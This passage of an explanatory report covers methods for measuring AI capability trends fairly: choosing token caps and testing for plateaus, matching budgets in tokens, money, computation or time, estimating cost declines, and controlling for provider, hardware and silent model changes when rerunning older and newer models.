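TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because it was measured over a narrow range of token budgets. The benchmark's public rules set time limits with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the maximum, and the study's cap was only 1.4 times that. Over this range, the curve rose more steeply than the Humanity's Last Exam curve did on average. AISI's follow-up to the study, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved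 performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

HealthBench scores really were flat, at least in this scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold and warn that another might have made better use of the extra tokens.

### Testing for a plateau

To check whether a cap is high enough, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

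Here $y$ is in per cent. Dividing by $\log_{10} 2$, which is about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at the cap of 10 million, $g$ is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points. The curve is still rising, so 63% is a lower bound on what the model can do in this setup. The model might not reach 73% at 100 million tokens, because the curve may flatten before then.

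McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if $g$ is below 1 point, or a gain of less than 0.3 points on the last doubling. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all six had flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early while later ones generally kept improving, so a low cap there would have hidden progress by the newer models only.

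The threshold is so strict that very few runs can decide the result. Pooling both conditions gives a model 120 runs on FrontierMath. A single success in the last doubling then adds 0.83 points, which makes $g$ 2.8 and counts as continued growth. On a benchmark with 1,000 runs per model, four successes in the last doubling are enough. It helps to report the number of these successes along with $g$.

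A curve can also flatten because something other than the token budget, such as a turn limit, ends the runs. In the AISI study, 92% to 100% of unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of the unsolved runs with feedback used up all 10 million tokens.

A token cap that was high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found plateaus in every release period, but the largest useful budget grew over time. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test for each new model.

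### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher on a benchmark by solving tasks that the older one could not, by succeeding more often on tasks that both can solve, or by using fewer tokens and so finishing more tasks before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success does not count. Reliability is the model's success rate on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

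For each benchmark, they estimated how these quantities changed with release date on tasks of average difficulty. They also included ten models' results on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Converted into changes from the oldest model to the newest, their estimates are:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
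| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach, which improved on all six benchmarks, and reliability, which improved on five. Efficiency improved on four. Their conclusion reflects how consistently each measure improved more than how much it improved, since a 75% reduction in token use is substantial.

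The efficiency figures may be biased because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. Their average could therefore rise even if they used fewer tokens on every task. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that all the models could solve. The reductions in token use remained, at 60% on the capture-the-flag tasks, 39% on TerminalBench, 37% on HealthBench and 22% on SWE-Bench Pro. Humanity's Last Exam again showed no clear change, and FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for the check. The analysis did not reliably show whether the reductions were larger on hard or easy tasks, because the result depended on which tasks were included.

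The token cap affects which of these improvements a capability series can show. A model that needs a quarter of its predecessor's tokens gains most under a tight cap, where the predecessor ran out. A new ability to solve long tasks may appear only under a loose cap. On FrontierMath, the capture-the-flag tasks and TerminalBench, the gains in what models could solve were concentrated on harder tasks, so a tight cap is likely to miss much of the progress there.

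### Attempts and feedback are part of the budget

Two tests with the same token cap can still allow different numbers of submissions. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's success on its first submission with its success after all its submissions. The further submissions added 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

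Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points if it did not. If an older model had one submission and a newer one had many with feedback, the difference in rules alone could produce a 25-point gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, extra submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success.

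The scoring rule also affects the results. The study gave credit if any submission was correct, even when the model could not know which one was. A user with five different answers and no answer key would do worse. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

An evaluator can also divide a token budget among several independent runs and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. Using the same budget for ten short runs instead of one long one raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs, presumably because they needed a longer run. Dividing the budget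 can therefore make progress look slower, even though every model gets the same number of tokens.

Two models allowed the same number of attempts can use different numbers of tokens. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares an open coding model before and after further training. With up to five attempts per task, the original used about 8.2 million tokens per task and solved at least 50% of the tasks. A version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, used about 6.3 million and solved at least 60%. The test stopped after the first success, so the better model also needed fewer attempts.

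### How the cap changes the trend

A token cap can change the slope of a capability trend, as AISI's series of cyber time horizons shows. AISI uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%, and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap leads to underestimates of what models can do. AISI uses it to keep results comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated.

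The follow-up to McFadyen and colleagues' study nevertheless estimates horizons at larger budgets. AISI found that the trend among the best models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. This divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a doubling time of eight months would become five.

This correction does not apply to AISI's better-known doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI estimated that figure from models released since late 2024. It did so in February 2026, before it had results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 would therefore apply a correction from a different period.

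AISI explains the steeper slope by the fact that longer tasks require more tokens. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human needs. Token use grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A cap on tokens therefore works like a rough cap on task length.

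If an agent needs 2 million tokens for each hour a task takes a human, a cap of 2.5 million tokens makes all tasks longer than 75 minutes impossible. Suppose an older model can do 30-minute tasks and one released a year later can do 8-hour tasks. Under this cap, the measured horizon rises from 30 minutes to 75, or 1.3 doublings. Under a cap of 50 million tokens, it rises from 30 minutes to 8 hours, or four doublings. The same two models therefore give a doubling time of about 276 days under the low cap and 91 days under the high one.

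Real tasks vary widely in how many tokens they need, so the cut-off is more gradual and the distortion smaller. Still, increasing the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised AISI's estimated horizon at the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, so AISI's trend became steeper. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, in which one model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget went from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

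Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why models now use more compute. They take on larger tasks, and they may also spend more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. AISI's explanation relies on the first. If that explanation is right, the larger budget is not simply a way to get a better score. Fifty million tokens for a 14-hour task is about 3.6 million per human hour, which would not be excessive for a one-hour task.

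But the proportional relationship has clear exceptions. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. Either these tasks need unusually few tokens for their length, or the newest models use tokens much more efficiently. AISI expects that tasks may require fewer tokens as models improve.

The exponent also doesn't account for tasks that no model solved, which may need the most tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles, but counted only puzzles the model solved at least half the time. It also shows that stricter selection of this kind lowers the exponent.

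The 60% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. AISI also used a penalised curve fit, which can produce a horizon estimate even when a model solves nearly every task. METR's correction in March 2026 showed that such a penalty can inflate the estimates for the strongest models.

Other results suggest the steepening depends on the benchmark. MIRI found no consistent trend over time in how much models gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in token budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but found little or no such pattern on the other three. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the model's time horizon barely changed.

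A low token cap can still show which model is better. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, while the full test took 5 runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict from such data which new tasks a new model would solve. A low cap is therefore safer for ranking models than for measuring how fast they improve.

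### Choosing and reporting the limits

The cap should be based on the newest model, because it is most likely to need the tokens. Human task times give a starting point. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. At the same rate, a benchmark with eight-hour tasks would need at least 12 million tokens per run, and a sensible first trial might allow several times as many.

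The evaluator then runs the newest model on a sample of tasks that includes the longest ones, and calculates $g$. If the curve is still rising, they double the cap and try again. Once the curve is flat, every model in the series gets that cap. Older models will not always use all of it, especially if the scaffold ends runs that keep producing the same answer.

AISI and Irregular suggest another way to choose a cap, by picking the one with the lowest cost per success. This suits someone who wants to use a model economically, but it can set the cap too low for measuring a trend. Suppose 100 runs with a cap of 5 million tokens produce 40 successes and use 350 million tokens in total, or 8.8 million per success. Doubling the cap produces 46 successes but uses 635 million tokens, or 13.8 million per success. Someone minimizing cost per success would choose the lower cap, yet $g$ at the higher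 one is 20 points, so the curve is far from flat.

If a plateau is too expensive to reach, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. The evaluator can publish both success curves and describe the highest scores as lower bounds. Matched budgets also help when an older model's runs had a smaller cap and the developer has since withdrawn the model. The evaluator can then make a fair comparison at the old cap by reading the newer model's score from its curve. If the older model's curve had already flattened, its final score is also a reasonable estimate for larger budgets, though the evaluator should label it as an estimate.

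Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before each reply and therefore how much of the token budget they use. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of 200 episodes at medium effort and 69.0% at high effort. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of episodes are independent, but it is as large as many gains between model releases.

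An evaluator should set the effort explicitly, because a developer can change the default. The names of the settings do not match across companies, and the same name may mean a different amount of thinking in two generations. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call for both. Recording how many reasoning tokens each model used lets the evaluator check whether the settings were comparable. A change of effort, like a change to the scaffold, calls for a new version of the test.

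Published results often omit these limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 46% did not give the number of submissions allowed.

The most useful single addition would be the share of each model's runs that failed because they reached the token limit. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, counts these runs separately. Of 5,250 runs, 2,424 succeeded, 169 failed because they used up the budget, and 2,657 failed for other reasons. The success rate was 46.2%, and it would have been 49.4% if every cut-off run had succeeded.

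The same calculation puts limits on the difference between two models' scores, if the share of runs cut off is available for each. Suppose an older model scores 40% with 2% of its runs cut off, and a newer one scores 55% with 20% cut off. With no cut-offs, the gain could be anywhere from 13 points (55 − 42) to 35 points (75 − 40). Reading a sample of the cut-off runs can narrow this range, because a model that was still debugging a working solution had a much better chance of finishing than one repeating a failed approach.

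## Matching budgets in tokens, money or time

Two models with the same token cap may still use different amounts of money, computation or time. One may cost five times as much per token as the other, require four times as much computation, or take twice as long. An evaluator could match the models on any of these instead, and the choice can change which model scores higher.

### One pair of models, five comparisons

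Suppose an older model came out two years ago at \$10 per million tokens, and the companies that host it now charge \$5. A newer model has just come out at \$2. It is smaller and cheaper to run, but it works through more text before it finds a solution. These are invented success rates, in per cent:

| Tokens per task | 0.5 million | 1 million | 2 million | 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 46 | 49 | 50 |
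| Newer model | 25 | 38 | 48 | 52 |

The older model uses 200 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to process each token, and the newer one uses 50 billion. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token. In an hour, the older model gets through 0.5 million tokens and the newer one through 1 million. Five ways of giving both models the same budget then produce five different results:

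| Budget per task | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million tokens | 0.5 million tokens, 40% | 0.5 million tokens, 25% | −15 |
| One hour | 0.5 million tokens, 40% | 1 million tokens, 38% | −2 |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ operations | 0.5 million tokens, 40% | 2 million tokens, 48% | +8 |
| \$5 at release prices | 0.5 million tokens, 40% | 2.5 million tokens, 52% | +12 |
| \$5 at today's prices | 1 million tokens, 46% | 2.5 million tokens, 52% | +6 |

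The newer model scores 15 points lower than the older one when both use the same number of tokens, but 12 points higher when the same amount of money is spent on each. The ranking reverses because \$5 originally bought 0.5 million of the older model's tokens and now buys 2.5 million of the newer model's.

The size of the budget matters too. With 2.5 million tokens each, the newer model leads by 2 points. If $y(t)$ is a model's success rate with a budget of $t$ tokens and $p$ is its price per token, its score for $m$ dollars is $y(m/p)$. Switching from tokens to money therefore stretches each model's curve horizontally by a different factor. The unit matters only for budgets at which at least one model is still improving, because stretching a flat curve doesn't change it.

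### What each unit measures

Matching budgets in tokens is useful for measuring how much a model can do with a given amount of reading and writing. The evaluator needs no price list, and the result stays valid when prices change. But the amount of text in a token varies between model families, because each has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The same file might take up 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another.

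Token counts are harder to check when a model's reasoning is hidden. According to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, developers of most recent closed models do not share the raw reasoning and use smaller models to transcribe it. The length of the visible text is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens the model used, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's count.

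Giving each model the same budget in money, at the prices charged when it came out, shows what a user could get for that sum at the time. This is the right unit for forecasting when AI will do a job for less than a person charges. But cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and promotional offers then count as progress, along with better models.

A sum of money can also buy very different amounts of work from the same model. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, a job of 1,000 reviews costs \$105 on standard terms. Accepting the results later, in a batch, halves the cost to \$52.50. If the provider can also reuse text it has already processed (cached text), the cost falls to \$18.75. Discounts on cached text matter especially for agents, which resend the conversation at every step. An evaluator who sets a budget in dollars should state the price list and the discounts.

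Matching budgets in money at a single date's prices suits a buyer choosing between the two models today, but it ignores what the older model used to cost. For closed models this often makes no difference, because developers rarely change a model's price after release. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one such change in its data. Prices of open models change more and sometimes rise, because a model's lowest available price goes up when the cheapest hosts stop offering it.

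Equal computation shows how efficiently a model turns arithmetic into results, and it helps in forecasting what a given stock of chips could do. For a model that uses $N$ parameters per token and processes $n$ tokens, the number of operations is roughly

$$C \approx 2Nn$$

The formula leaves out the extra computation that very long contexts require, and $n$ should exclude cached text, which the model does not process again. The bigger obstacle is that developers of closed models rarely publish $N$, so outsiders can usually match computation only between open models.

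An equal limit on elapsed time suits work with a deadline, such as defending a network during an attack. The score then depends partly on how fast the servers and tools run. Reasoning can use up much of the limit. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that measures models' performance and prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash took 14.94 seconds to begin its answer with reasoning switched on and 0.43 seconds with it off, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. That extra delay on each of 100 calls would add 24 minutes to an agent's run, more than the median time limit on TerminalBench. A faster server could raise the agent's score without any change to the model, so a time-limited series needs the same hardware and host throughout, or at least a record of both.

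### How much progress comes with higher spending

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, measures how far benchmark scores have risen because people ran more expensive models. It is a separate study from the scaffold analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues collected the lowest token prices that Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and November 2025 from Internet Archive copies. They multiplied these prices by the token counts from Epoch AI's own runs of GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems. For GPQA-Diamond, this gave 138 data points from 93 models, because each change in a model's price counts as a new point.

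They then fitted two equations to the scores:

$$\text{logit(score)} = \alpha + \beta_t\, t + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{logit(score)} = \alpha' + \beta_t'\, t + \beta_p \log(\text{price}) + \varepsilon'$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, $t$ is time in years, and the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once. The coefficient $\beta_t$ measures how fast scores rose, while $\beta_t'$ measures how fast they rose among runs that cost the same.

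The main sample excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. On GPQA-Diamond, the yearly gain in log-odds is 1.30 without controlling for price and 0.68 after controlling for it. Models that started at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress is therefore associated with higher spending.

The difference between the two rates depends on how much a higher price helps and how fast prices rose. Here $\beta_p$ is 0.57, so a tenfold higher price goes with a rise from 50% to 64%. The paper does not give the base of its logarithm, but base 10 fits its other results. Dividing the difference between the rates, 0.62, by 0.57 gives 1.09 powers of ten, so the cost of a run in this sample rose about twelvefold a year.

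The result depends on the benchmark and on which models are in the sample. The table gives the yearly gain in logits, before and after the price enters the equation:

| Sample | GPQA-Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models not beaten on both score and price | 1.30 → 0.68 | 1.10 → 0.89 | 2.60 → 2.20 |
| All models | 0.96 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 2.60 → 2.00 |
| Record-setting models only | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.77 | 2.50 → 3.30 |

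Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may have improved models' coding and maths without directly making each run more expensive. The SWE-bench Verified figures are too uncertain to test this because the main sample has only 13 data points.

The bottom row is weak evidence that spending had no effect on the GPQA-Diamond records. It has only seven points, and records rise with time by definition. Date alone explains 97% of their variation, which leaves almost nothing for price to explain. The main sample, by contrast, overstates the link between price and score, because it keeps an expensive model only if that model scores higher than the cheaper models before it. The sample of all models has no such rule, and its trend still falls by 39%, so the link on GPQA-Diamond is probably real.

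Even so, the regression cannot show that half of the progress would have disappeared if spending had stayed constant, because it mostly compares different models rather than the same model at different budgets. A run can be expensive because the model is large, it reasons for a long time or its developer charges a high margin, and a single price coefficient covers all three. Developers may also charge more for a model because it scores well. In that case, the price partly measures ability, and holding it constant removes some real progress. A crossed experiment like AISI's, which runs old and new models each over a range of budgets, avoids this problem.

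The 0.68 is also a trend at fixed money, so it includes the benefit of cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computation each year. If extra computation helps as much as extra spending does in their equation, cheaper hardware contributes $0.57 \times \log_{10} 1.43$, or about 0.09 a year. The trend at fixed computation would be about 0.59.

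### The falling cost of a given score

The same data can also show how the cost of reaching a fixed score changes. For their main sample, Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). Over the same period, however, the cost of running the record-setting models rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill, at successive dates over three years. The options differed in model, reasoning setting and token budget (Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves $0.53^4$, or 8%, of the original cost after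 a year, a fall of about 13-fold.

This average combines quite different rates. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths. They fell fastest for scores that models had only just reached, with the decline slowing from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Costs can also fall in steps. On FrontierMath they changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026).

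The study's best-known example is therefore not typical. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond fell from 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop in just under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, six times the average rate. The starting date is also doubtful. Roodman and Bye say o3 came out on 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April.

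Such estimates track the cheapest option at each date, so they apply to users who keep switching to it. Zhu's own index, which measures price per token across the whole market, falls by only about 40% a year.

### What a fixed sum buys over time

If the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, a sum that pays for one run now will pay for about 13 runs at that score a year later. The amount of computation it buys grows more slowly, because part of the saving comes from smaller models and shorter answers, which need less computation. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year. If users get the full benefit, a fixed sum buys 3.3 times as much computation after three years and 7.3 times as much after five. Falling profit margins would raise both figures.

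A series with a fixed dollar budget therefore gives later models far more computation than earlier ones. Suppose a model's score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation. Growth in computation of 49% a year then adds $10 \times \log_{10} 1.49$, or 1.7 points, each year. After five years, the series would have risen by almost 9 points even if every model in it were equally good.

This rise is real for someone who wants to know what \$10 will buy. To measure how much the models improved, the evaluator can cancel it by shrinking the later budgets. At 49% a year, a \$10 budget from two years ago matches about \$4.50 today. This only approximates equal computation, since a company's prices do not follow its hardware costs exactly.

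### Keeping the choice open

For a capability series, the best starting point is usually to give every model the same high token cap, because the choice between tokens, money and time stops mattering once a larger budget no longer raises scores. If the evaluator can't reach that point, no single unit is right for every reader. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it runs rather than when it trains.

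An evaluator can draw such a plot in several units from one set of runs if the records are detailed enough. For every call to the model, the log should include the number of new input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens, and how long the call took. It should also include how long tools ran, the host and the prices on that day. Anyone can then convert the token curve to money at that day's prices or another date's.

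The conversion works only up to the cap. In the invented example, an evaluator who stopped both models at 0.5 million tokens would have spent \$5 per task on the older model and \$1 on the newer one, and could not tell from the log what the newer model would have done with the other \$4.

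## Running both models and separating the difference from noise

Once the tasks, scaffold and budget are settled, it is safer to run the older model again alongside the newer one than to rely on a score from its release. The older model usually has such a score, and reusing it would halve the cost, but it also depends on the servers, interface and hardware of the time, which nobody recorded in full. The evaluator can still use the old score as a check. If the original run gave 58% and the new one gives 52%, the evaluator can look for the cause before it distorts the trend.

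### The joint run

1. Pin both models to dated versions. A general name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month.
2. Use one provider and one period for both. If no provider offers both models, use each developer's own service in the same weeks.
3. Interleave the runs. Give each task to both models before moving on to the next task, and alternate which model goes first, so that a bad hour on the testing machines affects both.
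4. Repeat every task several times with each model.
5. Inspect all runs that ended in an error. Repeat those that failed for reasons outside the model, with the same rule for both models.
6. Store every transcript, which Anthropic defines as the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Keep the final files and the grade for each task with it.

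METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but it often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. With error checks and human review, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and a provider can change something in that time.

A null test can reveal such a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An evaluator can likewise compare the older model's runs from the first and second weeks. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the setup has drifted.

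### Faults at the provider

Many of the differences that Epoch AI found between hosts of open models came from failed requests. Epoch AI retried these up to three times, but some hosts still refused them because too many had arrived at once. Others cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised, and a few answers ran past a ten-minute time limit. Amazon Bedrock ignored the reasoning setting for gpt-oss because it did not get the correct value from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the established Qwen3.

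The interface can affect scores even if every request succeeds. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface instead of Chat Completions, which nearly all providers support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies are describing their own products, but the differences are large enough that an evaluator should test a new model through its developer's recommended interface before settling on a common one.

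When a request still failed, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer, because it wanted to measure the hosts. In a capability series, the same rule would bias the trend. Suppose an older model answers 80% of questions correctly and a newer one 85%, but the host loses 1% of the older model's requests and 7% of the newer one's. The recorded scores are 0.99 × 80 = 79.2% and 0.93 × 85 = 79.1%, so the 5-point gain disappears. Rerunning the older model does not fix this, because its host has had time to repair the early faults and the newer model's host has not.

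Leaving out the failed requests can also bias the result. Hard questions tend to need long answers, which are more likely to hit a time limit, so the remaining questions would be easier than the full set. It is better to repeat the request until it works, which is roughly what Epoch AI does for its public results. If a task never runs properly for one model, the evaluator should leave it out for both. Failures that the model causes, such as repeating a passage until it runs out of tokens, should still count.

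### Hardware and time limits

Agents also need a computer to work on, and its memory and processing power can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that changing only the hardware limits moved a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. The experiment ran the same tasks with the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest gave each task exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends and stopped the task's virtual computer if it used more, while the loosest had no cap.

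Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest resource limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points, so the extra memory was making tasks easier. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The same memory limit can therefore favour one model over another.

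The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the task stops. On Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount prevented most crashes without significantly changing the score.

When runs have a time limit, server speed also affects scores, and it can change within a day. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure by how much. They suggest spreading runs over several days and times. They also advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the hardware settings are known and match.

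### Models that change without a new name

Pinning a version does not guarantee that the provider will keep serving the same model. The provider can fine-tune the model, compress it or change its system prompt, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists all three as changes a user might want to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months, counting each model at each provider as a separate endpoint. It found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

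Running the test every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is cheap enough to run throughout an evaluation. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over two periods. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

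However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter supplied the log-probabilities. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and no provider confirmed what had changed. A detected change may not affect a benchmark score, so the evaluator should rerun some tasks to check.

Closed models can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug could have affected an agent for most of a run. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's platform, so two evaluators testing the same model in the same week could have gotten different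 results by using different platforms.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem may therefore have had little effect on an ordinary benchmark score.

Products change more often than models do. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This did not affect the model's weights or the developer interface. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, found that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and removed it four days later. Benchmark scores measured in Claude Code with default settings could have fallen that spring without any change in the models.

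### When the older model is gone

Sometimes nobody can rerun the older model, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. If the model's weights are open, an evaluator can keep it runnable by saving a copy of the model and the software that runs it. For a closed model, the evaluator has to rely on old records.

If the transcripts and final files are still available, the evaluator can apply a repaired grader, find runs that failed because of server errors, and calculate the score at a smaller token budget. The evaluator can also use the grades for each task to make a paired comparison with the newer model, which gives a smaller margin of error than an unpaired one. But the evaluator cannot tell from transcripts what the model would have done with different tools or a different interface.

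A third model can help if it is still available and someone ran it alongside the retired one. Suppose the retired model scored 40% and the third model 52% in the old setup. In today's setup, the third model scores 55% and the newest 70%. The estimated gain from the retired model to the newest is (52 − 40) + (70 − 55) = 27 points, compared with 30 if the evaluator subtracts 40 from 70. This assumes that today's setup would have raised the retired model's score by the same 3 points as the third model's. Adding the two differences also increases the error. If each has an independent margin of 5 points, their sum has a margin of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or about 7.

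If the old results cover only some of the tasks, the evaluator can compare the models on those tasks. The margin of error will be wider, but the comparison requires no assumption about a third model.

### The error of a difference

Suppose an older model answers 158 of 198 questions correctly and a newer one 172, with one run each. The scores are 79.8% and 86.9%, a gain of 7.1 points. The evaluator needs the standard error of that gain to judge whether chance could explain it.

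A score $p$ on $n$ independent questions has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

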